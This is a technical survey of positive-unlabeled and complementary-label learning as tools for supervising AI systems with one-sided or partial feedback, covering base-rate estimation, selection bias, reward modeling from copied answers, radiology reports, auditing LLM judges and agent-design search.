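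A developer who ignores the hidden faults has a worse problem. If 10% of the "sound" labels are wrong, a model that rejects 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones appears to have an error rate 5.6 percentage points higher than its true rate, because some of its correct rejections count as mistakes.

One-sided feedback has the greatest advantage over labels when the labels have systematic errors. The persuadable reviewer approved all 1,500 changes with persuasive explanations, 900 of which were faulty. Suppose the company instead has the 600 faults that engineers confirmed with tests, and that the tests find one fault in five whether or not the explanation is persuasive. About 180 of the 600 will then be persuasive changes, which is 30% of the confirmed faults. Persuasive changes are only 15% of the pool, so their fault rate must be twice the base rate of 30%, or 60%. The same calculation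 gives 25% for the other changes, and both figures match the true rates.

### Where does the base rate come from?

That calculation used the true base rate of 30%. To see what a wrong one does, compare the model from before, which rejects 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, with a lenient model that rejects 50% and 2%. Their true error rates are 13% and 16.4%. The table shows the error rates that the PU formula gives for different assumed base rates:

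| Assumed base rate | First model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| 25% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 30% (true) | 13.0% | 16.4% |
| 40% | 7.0% | 16.4% |

A developer who assumes 20% will choose the lenient model, which is worse. Because that base rate of faults is too low, the formula counts too many of the first model's rejections as mistakes. Assuming too high a base rate favours models that reject too much.

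Kiryo and colleagues tested assumed base rates up to 20% above or below the true value, so for a true rate of 50%, they tried rates from 40% to 60%. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On three of the four datasets, a slight overestimate worked at least as well as the true value. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher assumed rate makes their correction act more often, which limits overfitting.

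*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) shows why a developer needs either the base rate or some further assumption. Suppose a model cannot tell any two changes apart. The confirmed faults then look exactly like the pool, whether 30% or 70% of all changes are faulty. The model should pass everything at 30% and reject everything at 70%, but the data are identical in both cases. If it chooses wrongly, its error rate is 70% when it could have been 30%, or 2.3 times as high. The paper proves that without the base rate or a further assumption, no method can guarantee a lower ratio than this, and that the ratio rises to 9 when the possible base rates are 10% and 90%.

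A rough estimate of the base rate helps only if it is close enough to the true rate. If the true rate is 30% and the assumed rate is 25%, the guarantee is an error of at most 1.5 times the best possible, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The multiplier is 1.7 if the assumed rate is 40%. It is 3 if the assumed rate is 20%, which is worse than the guarantee for having no estimate.

The base rate matters less if the developer only wants to rank changes. The developer can pair confirmed faults with changes from the pool and measure how often a model gives the confirmed fault the higher risk score. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a model that does better on this test, on average over many pairs, also ranks faulty changes above sound ones more often. The faults hidden in the pool lower every model's result on this test in a predictable way, so they don't change which model is best.

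The base rate can come from a group judgement, such as the company's overall removal rate. A developer can also estimate it from the confirmed cases and the pool. Suppose 10% of confirmed faults remove a login check, and 3% of all changes in the pool do. If the base rate were above 30%, faults that remove a login check would make up more than 3% of the pool, so 30% is an upper limit. Every kind of change gives such a limit, and the lowest is the natural estimate.

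This estimate is correct if at least one kind of change is always faulty. If every kind includes some sound changes, even the lowest limit is too high. The general version of this condition, irreducibility, requires that the distribution of sound changes is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of faulty ones. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a penalty that counters some estimators' tendency to overestimate, but Hirose and colleagues note that every estimator needs some assumption about the two classes and that irreducibility is generally difficult to check.

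Hirose and colleagues offer an alternative. Suppose that among sound changes, the length of a change is unrelated to the time of day it was submitted, but that faulty changes tend to be both long and late. Length and lateness will then be correlated in the whole pool. The developer subtracts more and more of the pattern found in the confirmed faults, until the two features are unrelated in what remains. The share subtracted at that point estimates the base rate of faults. Two different shares can meet this condition, in which case a second pair of features may be needed to choose between them. The researchers also provide a statistical test of the assumption, which has the advantage of needing no labelled sound changes.

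### Which faults do supervisors confirm?

The PU formula also requires the confirmed faults to be a random sample of all faults. This is a strong assumption in oversight, because supervisors confirm the faults that are easiest to find. For example, they are more likely to confirm a crash that leaves an error message than a subtle security hole that may leave no trace.

Suppose persuasive explanations discourage the engineers from testing. They confirm only 45 of the 900 persuasive faults (5%) and 555 of the 2,100 others (26%). Persuasive changes now make up 7.5% of the confirmed faults and 15% of the pool, so the formula puts their fault rate at half the base rate:

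| | Persuasive changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 60% | 25% |
| Estimate from random confirmation | 60% | 25% |
| Estimate from biased confirmation | 15% | 33% |

The model again learns that a persuasive explanation is a sign of sound code. Checking the 600 confirmed faults or the base rate would not reveal this mistake, because all the faults are real and the base rate is exactly right.

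A standard remedy is to weight each confirmed fault by one divided by its chance of confirmation. Each of the 45 persuasive faults would get a weight of 20, and each of the 555 others a weight of about 3.8, which restores the true totals of 900 and 2,100. *PUe* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with existing PU methods. But the developer must estimate the chances of confirmation, and the paper shows that these estimates cannot be completely unbiased. The remedy also fails for any kind of fault that supervisors never confirm, because there are no confirmed cases to weight.

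Selection bias is less harmful if some rule available to the model perfectly separates faulty changes from sound ones. The developer can then look for the rule that rejects every confirmed fault and as little of the pool as possible, without knowing the base rate. With this method, the developer never treats a shortage of confirmed persuasive faults as evidence that persuasive changes are sound. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that bias then only increases the number of confirmed faults needed. In the example, persuasive changes are a quarter as common among the confirmed faults as among all faults, so the developer would need roughly four times as many confirmed faults. That many biased examples would not help the ordinary PU formula. Real faults, however, can rarely be separated perfectly by a rule.

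The developer can also choose which changes the engineers test, instead of waiting for faults to appear. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) models a supervisor who examines whatever the developer selects. The supervisor recognises a positive example with a fixed probability. If the example is negative or goes unrecognised, the developer learns nothing. The method keeps the rules that fit the confirmed cases and selects only examples on which those rules disagree. A missing confirmation can't eliminate a rule that rejects too much, so the method also discards rules that would reject more of the pool than the base rate allows. If the base rate is unknown, the method narrows it down as it goes.

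According to the upper bound, a supervisor who recognises one positive in five needs about five times as many queries as one who recognises them all, while cutting the target error from 1% to 0.1% takes only about 1.5 times as many if everything else stays the same. These results assume that a perfect rule exists and that every positive is equally easy to recognise. Choosing what to test can prevent engineers from neglecting persuasive changes, but it doesn't make a subtle security hole as easy to find as a crash.

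### Can a model learn from confirmed cases alone?

Without a pool, a model that rejects everything fits all the data. A cautious developer can consider all the rules that fit the confirmed faults and reject a change only if all of them would reject it. This method never rejects a sound change if the true rule is among those considered.

Confirmed cases of one kind work well for learning some simple rules. Suppose a change is faulty exactly when its length falls between two unknown limits, and the confirmed faults range from 40 to 900 lines. Every rule of this form that fits those faults must reject all lengths in that range, so the model rejects those lengths and no others. As more confirmed faults arrive, the ends of the range approach the true limits.

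Learning from confirmed faults alone fails for rules that are only slightly more complicated. Suppose each change is a point on a plane, with its length on one axis and the number of files it affects on the other, and a straight line separates faulty changes from sound ones. The area rejected by every rule that fits the confirmed faults is the smallest convex polygon containing them. If the faults lie along a circle, each one is outside the polygon formed by the others, so a model that rejects only changes inside this polygon misses nearly every new fault. Also rejecting changes in the gaps between confirmed faults is no safer, because all the sound changes might lie in one of those gaps.

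*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the known condition for learning from positive examples alone. Such learning is possible only if the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is, stays finite after adding every area where a finite number of the original rules overlap. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line fail this condition because their overlaps include polygons with any number of sides.

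Their new results concern a learner that must choose one of the original rules, and so can't use an overlap as its answer. Suppose the allowed rules are "only fault type 1 exists", "only type 2 exists", and "types 1, 2 and one other type exist". A learner that has seen many faults of types 1 and 2 should reject just those two, but no allowed rule does this. It can instead pick the third type at random from a long list, which makes it unlikely that the type covers many sound changes. Ben-David and colleagues prove that learning under this restriction is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the learner can always randomize in this way. This disproves a conjecture from 1987. They also found sets of rules that a randomized learner can learn but no deterministic learner can.

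Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, prove that a rough substitute for a perfect pool is enough to make every set of rules with a finite VC dimension learnable, including straight lines, as long as the substitute doesn't make any common kind of example too rare. For example, if half the pool is the right kind of code changes and half is unrelated code, every kind of change is at least half as common in the pool as it should be. Their guarantee then requires about four times as much data as with a perfect pool. Choosing any rule that fits the data can fail in this setting, so they use a more cautious procedure that repeatedly looks for rules that reject less. The result again assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the confirmed faults are a random sample of all faults. A company could therefore use last year's code changes as its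 pool, as long as they include enough of every kind of change that its AI agent now writes.

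## Does one-sided feedback work in practice?

In experiments, PU learning usually does much better than counting every unlabeled example as negative. It is harder to tell whether one-sided feedback can beat full labels, because a study must test both, using full labels with the kinds of mistakes supervisors really make. Most researchers instead take labels they treat as correct, hide some of them, and measure how much a model can still learn. A 2026 study of chest X-ray reports comes closest to a real test.

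### Seventeen methods and no overall winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 17 PU methods under the same conditions. They used two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and two smaller datasets of digits and letters. In each, they divided the classes into positive and negative, kept the labels of some positives and hid all other labels. The table shows the percentage of new photographs that some of the methods classified correctly. Each set of photographs appears twice because they divided its ten classes in two ways.

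| Method | CIFAR-10, first division | CIFAR-10, second division | ImageNette, first division | ImageNette, second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PU formula (2015) | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Non-negative correction (2017) | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| CVIR (2021) | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| Dist-PU (2022) | 87.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Best of all 17 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

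Dist-PU, which makes the predicted share of positives match the base rate, came first in one column but was 16 points behind the best method in another. CVIR looks for the examples in the pool that are most likely to be negative and trains on them as ordinary negatives. It was never more than two points behind the best method. The plain formula, which is the oldest method, stayed within about four points of the best.

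The plain formula did this well only when the confirmed positives were put back into the pool. Without them, its accuracy in the last column fell from 72.6% to 60.4%. When they were left out, extra confirmed positives made such methods worse, because removing more of them distorted the pool's base rate further.

The confirmed positives in this benchmark were sampled at random and labelled correctly, so the results show how well PU learning works when its assumptions hold. PUe, which corrects for selection bias, had no bias to correct and did poorly. The datasets are small, and the benchmark doesn't compare PU learning with a model trained on full labels.

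### Choosing settings without correct labels

Developers normally choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training by trying several combinations and keeping the one that does best on held-out labelled examples. One-sided feedback provides no labelled negatives for this. Many PU researchers have used labelled negatives anyway, and Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that another recent benchmark, PU-Bench, does the same.

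They tested two substitutes. One is to estimate accuracy by applying the PU formula to held-out positives and a held-out part of the pool, which requires the base rate. For CVIR, settings chosen this way gave accuracy one to three points lower than settings chosen using correct labels. For a method called Holistic-PU, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell 32 points, from 82% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A developer who has only one-sided feedback therefore couldn't rely on a published figure of 82%.

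The other substitute is the ranking test, which compares confirmed positives with the pool and doesn't need the base rate. But a model that ranks well may still classify badly. On CIFAR-10, a method called P3MIX-E, tuned using this test, scored a random positive above a random negative 93% of the time, yet its accuracy was 50% because it labelled every image positive. This problem matters more for a company that needs a cutoff for blocking faulty changes than for a reward model.

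Learning from label proportions has the same problem. A developer could hold out some bags and use them to calculate a loss that equals the single-example loss on average. But if the company held out 20 of its 100 teams, the estimate would be based on about as much information as 20 correct labels, which is too little to tell two similar settings apart.

### Learning from the answers that users copy

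Chatbot users give one-sided feedback without being asked. Someone who copies an answer into a document probably found it useful, but users who don't copy it may be just as satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on actions like this, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*.

Users copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. They often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat. ImplicitRM therefore assumes that every answer belongs to one of four hidden groups:

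| | User in the habit of copying | User not in the habit of copying |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User dislikes the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

Two estimators, both small networks on top of a frozen language model, are meant to distinguish the three uncopied groups. One estimates the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other the chance that the user would copy an answer they liked.

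Suppose the first estimator gives a factual answer and a chat reply the same 60% chance of being liked. The second estimates that users copy 90% of the factual answers they like and 10% of the chat replies they like. Nobody copied either one. For the factual answer, the chance of "liked but not copied" is 6% and the chance of "disliked" is 40%, so the probability that the user liked it falls to 6/46, or 13%. For the chat reply, the chances are 54% and 40%, so the probability falls only to 57%. In the next round of training, both estimators treat the factual answer as 13% liked and 87% disliked, and the chat reply as 57% liked and 43% disliked. The cycle then repeats.

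The data show only how often people copy. If they copy 9% of chat replies, they might like 90% of them and copy one in ten of those, or like 10% and copy nine in ten. The copying data alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two estimators are interchangeable in the formulas. The paper proves that the method's loss is correct on average, but the proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct. The developer therefore still faces the problem of the unknown base rate, and now needs a separate rate for every kind of answer.

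No user copied anything in the experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, split the ratings at the median into good and bad, and simulated the copying. HelpSteer contains ratings of helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF contains ratings of how severe a harm is. UltraFeedback contains ratings of overall quality, which GPT-4 supplied. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions account for:

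| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative PU correction | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, most of the improvement comes from no longer counting uncopied answers as bad, a change the 2017 correction already makes. ImplicitRM adds another 0.03 to 0.05 to the best earlier result, although a method called SelectMix had a lower average absolute error on both datasets. The treatment of uncopied answers can also matter more than model size. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM reached 0.75 with an 8-billion-parameter model, while counting uncopied answers as bad reached only 0.61 with a 32-billion-parameter model. The advantage shrinks as users copy more of the good answers. On UltraFeedback, it was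 about 0.65 when they copied 10% and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

The simulation leaves out the bias that motivates ImplicitRM. The chance that a simulated user copied an answer depended on whether the answer was good, not on whether it was a factual answer or a chat reply. The copied answers were therefore a random sample of the good ones, which is what ordinary PU learning assumes. Removing either half of ImplicitRM's correction lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to below 0.7, so both halves are useful. But these results can't show how well the method works when users copy some kinds of good answer far more than others.

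The researchers then used the reward models to train two small language models and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each response was safe. On HarmBench, one of the collections, 84% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses were judged safe after training with the reward model that counted silence as disapproval, compared with 91% for the best earlier method and 93% for ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 77%, 84% and 88%. The judge counted any firm refusal as safe, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The paper reports no test of whether the trained models still answered harmless requests.

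ImplicitRM therefore shows that sparse feedback is usable. It doesn't show whether that feedback is reliable, because the experiments treat the original ratings as correct and include no reward model trained on all of them. Copying by real users would also be weaker evidence than a failing test, because a user who believes a confident but wrong answer will copy it. A model trained on those copies will make the same mistake as one trained on the persuadable reviewer's labels.

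### Other people's writing as the pool

Ma, Zhao and colleagues use PU learning to make a language model write like a particular person. The person's past texts are the positives, and texts by other people are the pool. The texts are real, but nobody judged them, despite the "binary feedback" in the paper's title.

The table compares their method, C-BPO, with fine-tuning on the person's own texts and with BCO, an existing method that here treats everyone else's texts as bad examples. The scores measure how many words the model's text shares with what the person really wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1:

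| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own texts only | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| Other people's texts as bad examples | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

Training the model to avoid other people's texts slightly hurt its performance on all five tasks, but using those texts with the PU correction slightly improved it on all five.

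None of the texts in the pool are by the target person, so there is no real base rate. Ma, Zhao and colleagues instead use an estimate of how much the person's habits overlap with everyone else's. The best value for this estimate was higher when they filled the pool with texts by similar writers. A larger pool helped only when the person had written enough. With less than half of the person's history, using 1.5 texts by others for each of the person's own gave worse results than using one text by others for each.

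This study, too, shows only that one-sided data are usable. It has no unreliable labels to compare them with, because nobody can mislabel a text's author in this setup.

### Findings that radiologists leave out

Radiologists' reports are one-sided for practical reasons. If a report mentions fluid around the lungs, the fluid is very probably there. But a radiologist asked to check the position of a tube may not bother to mention a slightly enlarged heart.

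Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-examine X-rays from a public collection called CheXpert and compared their findings with the original reports:

| Finding | Left out of the report when present | Present when the report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 11% (16 of 142) | 20% (16 of 81) |
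| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 38% (21 of 55) | 10% (21 of 213) |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 44% (14 of 32) | 7% (14 of 195) |

These rates may be a little high, because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable. The last row shows that a low error rate can be misleading. When a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart is normal 93% of the time, but a model that takes silence to mean "normal" will still get the wrong label for 44% of enlarged hearts.

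A model trained to write such reports learns to leave out the same findings. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model edit each draft report into two versions, one with a particular finding and one without it. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the version without the finding whenever the original report doesn't mention it. Their method, PU-DPO, treats those cases as unlabeled and applies the PU formula to the DPO loss.

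The first test of PU-DPO used X-rays with confirmed positive and negative labels for pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. The researchers deleted the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports and trained models on the result. Ordinary DPO missed more real findings as the deletion rate rose. At the 30% rate, PU-DPO still caught 76–77% of them, with about as few false alarms as ordinary DPO, and its overall score stayed close to that of a model trained on the complete labels. Dr-DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy preferences, did not solve the problem. It gives less weight to examples that conflict with the model's predictions, which helps only if the model can already tell wrong labels from right ones.

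This experiment does bear on reliability. When a report doesn't mention a finding, treating that finding as "absent" gives every X-ray a full label, but some of those labels are wrong in the way that real reports are wrong. Treating it as "unknown" instead gave less detailed labels but a better model. However, the researchers deleted findings at random and gave PU-DPO the exact base rate, and a hospital would have neither advantage.

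The results on real reports are weaker. Kobayashi and colleagues used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled by majority vote. PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted findings than ordinary DPO, but the researchers warn that the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement. The correction didn't help for cardiomegaly, which had the highest omission rate in the review by the two radiologists. A statistical test suggested that the enlarged hearts radiologists mention look different from those they leave out, so the mentioned cases are not a random sample.

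The assumed base rate controlled how readily the model reported a finding. Kobayashi and colleagues consider a low estimate safer because it avoids invented findings, though it misses some real ones. Kiryo and colleagues had found that low estimates did more harm than high ones, but they counted all mistakes equally. A supervisor who is unsure of the base rate has to decide whether invented or missed findings are worse.

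### Correcting a machine judge

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. These judges give a verdict on every pair of answers, but they have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Two methods from June 2026 are meant to correct the verdicts with a small number of human checks. A "positive" here is a comparison where a person agreed with the judge.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) present one of them, PUAudit, in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. A reward model first turns each comparison into a list of numbers that represents the difference between the winning and losing answers. PUAudit then matches unchecked comparisons to similar ones that people have confirmed, stopping once it has matched the share of verdicts that are probably right, and reverses the verdicts that match poorly. The researchers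 estimate that share from comparisons where people agreed with the judge and others where they disagreed, so the method isn't purely one-sided.

The preferences are real human judgments from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, for example from 58% to 68% on programming. With a better judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose by 2 to 7 percentage points on four types and fell by less than a point on the other two. With Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, agreement on mathematics questions fell from 64% to 52%.

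The researchers also tried to fool the judges by padding the losing answers with redundant sentences, changing their tone or adding irrelevant text. The judges' agreement with people dropped sharply, and PUAudit restored much of it. This is relevant to reliability because the judges' labels cover every comparison but contain systematic errors, while the human confirmations are few but unaffected by the padding. However, PUAudit corrects a machine's errors, not human ones, and the researchers treat the human preferences as the truth throughout.

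PUAudit's success depends heavily on the model that produces the numbers. In a test where the judges agreed with people 69% of the time on average, using a reward model raised agreement to 74%. With one general-purpose text model, PUAudit reversed every verdict and agreement fell to 31%. With another, it reversed 31% of the verdicts, about the share that were wrong, but it reversed more correct verdicts than incorrect ones, so agreement fell to 61%. A developer couldn't have detected that failure by counting reversals. Choosing the right model requires correct labels, and the reward model that worked best was itself trained on preference data.

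The second method asks people about the comparisons it is least sure of. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, compared it with standard classifiers trained on more human labels. The table shows agreement with people on programming questions:

| Judge | Judge alone | Best standard classifier | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 63.2% (590 human labels) | 67.2% (about 101) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 59.2% (1,777 human labels) | 77.7% (about 279) |

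For GPT-5.4, the improvement is about 97 of 2,949 comparisons, or roughly one for each human check. For Qwen, which was barely better than chance, it is more than 2,000 comparisons, although the result varied by almost ten points between runs. Choosing the checks carefully explains only a small part of the benefit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA gained 3.3 points with selected checks and 2.8 with random ones. The step that spreads evidence from checked comparisons to similar unchecked ones mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell ten points below the judge's alone.

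AURA is thus a way to get more from a few full labels. The people who supplied the 101 labels were no more reliable than those who supplied the 590. A person checking a verdict can say "wrong" as easily as "right". AURA uses both answers, and there would be no reason to discard either.

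## Can experts who only rule answers out measure and improve a model?

PU learning deals with two classes, one of which the supervisor can confirm. Many questions have more than two possible answers, and an expert may be sure that one is wrong without knowing which is right. Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use these judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key. They then use the estimates to choose between designs for an AI agent.

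### Asking a specialist at random

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that decides whether a patient's illness comes from the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the gut. No doctor can reliably choose among the four, but each of four specialists can say whether an illness belongs to their own field. For every patient, the hospital asks one randomly chosen specialist whether the illness is in their field. A "yes" gives the right answer, which Yin and colleagues call an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one of the four answers and is called a complementary label.

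The hospital then compares the model's answers with the "no" labels. If the specialists are accurate, a right answer never matches the field that a specialist ruled out. A wrong answer is one of three wrong fields, and because the hospital chose the specialist at random, the ruled-out field is equally likely to be any of the three. A third of the model's wrong answers therefore match the ruled-out field. If 67 of 1,000 answers match, the model has probably made about 200 mistakes, and its accuracy is about 80%.

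In general, let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy and q the share of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option. Every right answer avoids that option, and so does a share (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the wrong ones:

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In the hospital, q is 0.933, and 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.8.

The accuracy estimate is reliable only if the wrong field to rule out is chosen at random. The model's true accuracy is 80%, but if doctors could choose the field, they might always pick an absurd one that the model never names. Then q would be 1 and the estimated accuracy 100%. If they always ruled out the most tempting wrong field, and the model named that field whenever it made a mistake, q would be 0.8 and the estimate 40%. People do have favourites when they can choose. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed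 online workers a photograph with four random labels and asked for any label that was wrong, and the workers picked "airplane" and "automobile" unusually often.

### How many "no" labels replace one right answer?

The estimator multiplies q by K − 1, which also magnifies chance variation. An ordinary label contributes a variance of A(1 − A) to the accuracy estimate, while a complementary label contributes (A + K − 2)(1 − A). Dividing the second by the first gives the number of complementary labels that are worth one ordinary label:

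1 + (K − 2)/A

If the model is 80% accurate on four-option questions, it takes 3.5 complementary labels to estimate its accuracy as precisely as one ordinary label would. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71. In the second case, the model is wrong four times out of five, but its answer matches the ruled-out option only about once in 19 questions, so most complementary labels reveal little.

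The protocol also produces "yes" labels, which can matter more than the "no" labels. With 16 specialists, 16 questions yield on average one "yes" and 15 "no" labels. At 20% accuracy, the 15 "no" labels together are worth about a fifth as much as the single "yes". With four specialists and 80% accuracy, three "no" labels together are worth nearly as much as one "yes".

A hospital that wants to test only one model can use fewer questions by choosing the specialist based on the model's answer. If the model answers "heart", the hospital asks the cardiologist. A "yes" means the model is right and a "no" means it is wrong, so each reply is as useful for testing that model as an ordinary label. Answers to random questions don't depend on the model, so the hospital can collect them once and use them to score any number of models.

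### Combining both kinds of label

Earlier methods mixed cheap and costly labels to train a model, but here the mixing only improves a measurement. Each kind of label gives its own estimate of the accuracy, and the combined estimate is a weighted average. Inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to the more precise estimate. If V_o is the variance of the ordinary estimate and V_c that of the complementary one, the ordinary estimate gets the weight

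V_c / (V_o + V_c)

Suppose the hospital has 300 ordinary labels and 900 complementary ones. If 3.5 complementary labels are as informative as one ordinary label, the 900 are equivalent to about 257 ordinary labels, so the ordinary estimate gets a weight of 300/557, or 54%. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error from 2.3 percentage points with the ordinary labels alone to 1.7.

The weights depend on the unknown accuracy, so the developer calculates them from the estimates. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy that makes the observed results most probable, which gave almost the same figures in their experiments.

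### Tests against known answers

Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They generated each complementary label from the answer key, by picking one of the wrong options at random. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano answered the questions, except in mathematics, where they used GPT-4.1-nano. The table gives estimated accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run in brackets:

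| Benchmark | Options | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | As many complementary labels | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH-MC | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
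| MATH-MC, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |

The estimates from ordinary labels alone used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate had the smallest standard deviation on every benchmark, and it was on average 1.4 points from the figure from the full answer key, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. But it used many more labels, because Yin and colleagues added K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one. On MMLU-Pro, the 2,700 extra labels improved precision about as much as 240 more ordinary labels would have.

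Two further tests came closer to a real division of expertise. In EDINET-Bench, the model reads a Japanese company's financial report and names its industry, and each of the 16 industries could have its own analyst. The ordinary labels gave an accuracy of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The complementary labels gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so they are almost useless alone. These figures are consistent with 31 of the 496 reports having ordinary labels and the other 465 having complementary ones. It takes about 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label, so the 465 are worth only six or seven ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds reduced the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

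An extended set of 3,269 reports lowered the combined standard deviation to 2.6 points. The method did better on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where the model was right about 70% of the time. Combining the labels reduced the standard deviation on that task from 0.96 to 0.73 points.

These experiments confirm the algebra and show how large the chance variation is. They don't test whether specialists are reliable, because no specialist answered a question and every generated "no" was correct. Yin and colleagues say that collecting labels on truly superhuman tasks would have cost too much. They also compared complementary labels only with correct ordinary labels, not with the unreliable ordinary labels a supervisor would otherwise have to use.

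### Choosing between agent designs

An estimate of accuracy can also guide improvement. ADAS and AFlow are programs that search for better agent designs. A language model proposes a workflow, such as drafting several answers and then choosing among them. The program scores the workflow on a set of questions and uses the scores to guide the next proposal. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on complementary labels. The search changes the instructions and steps around a language model but not the model itself.

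The designs found this way beat hand-designed workflows, including self-criticism and debate between models, on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. For the abstracts, ADAS found a design that lists the medical principles in the text and then uses that list to classify the abstract.

Yin and colleagues tried two scores, the raw share q and the corrected estimate (K − 1)q − (K − 2), and their main comparison reports whichever worked better. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting designs in percent:

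| Search program and score | GPQA | Mathematics | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, raw share | 47.2 | 88.1 | 61.6 |
| ADAS, corrected estimate | 42.4 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| AFlow, raw share | 47.2 | 86.5 | 68.5 |
| AFlow, corrected estimate | 47.2 | 86.8 | 68.9 |

A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which score to use, and with ADAS the wrong choice loses four to six points. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the extra variance of the corrected estimate. But the correction multiplies the gaps between designs and the noise by the same factor, so it can't change which of two designs scores higher on the same questions. The size of the numbers may have affected what the search tried next, or the differences may be chance variation between searches.

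The scores were noisy. The search on GPQA used 88 questions. With one complementary label per question, the estimated accuracy of a design that is 47% accurate would have a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 5 for the full answer key. Designs tested on the same questions can be compared somewhat more precisely, but the labels still gave the search weak guidance. The comparison was with hand-designed workflows, so part of the improvement may come from having a program search at all. Running the same search with random scores, and again with the full answer key, would show how much the complementary labels contributed.

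### How reliable must a "no" be?

The estimator assumes that a "no" is never wrong. As an illustration of what happens otherwise, suppose that a share e of the complementary labels, chosen at random, rule out the right answer. In those cases the model avoids the ruled-out option only when it is wrong, so the observed share becomes

(1 − e)q + e(1 − A)

Putting this into the estimator gives A − e(KA − 1). With four options (K = 4), 80% accuracy (A = 0.8) and e = 5%, the estimate is 11 percentage points too low.

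If 5% of ordinary labels name a random wrong option, the measured accuracy is too low by e(KA − 1)/(K − 1), or 3.7 points. At the same error rate, wrong complementary labels cause K − 1 times as much bias, because the estimator multiplies their effect by K − 1. Ruling out an option therefore gives less bias only if its error rate is less than 1/(K − 1) of the error rate for naming the answer. That is less than a third with four options and less than a fifteenth with 16.

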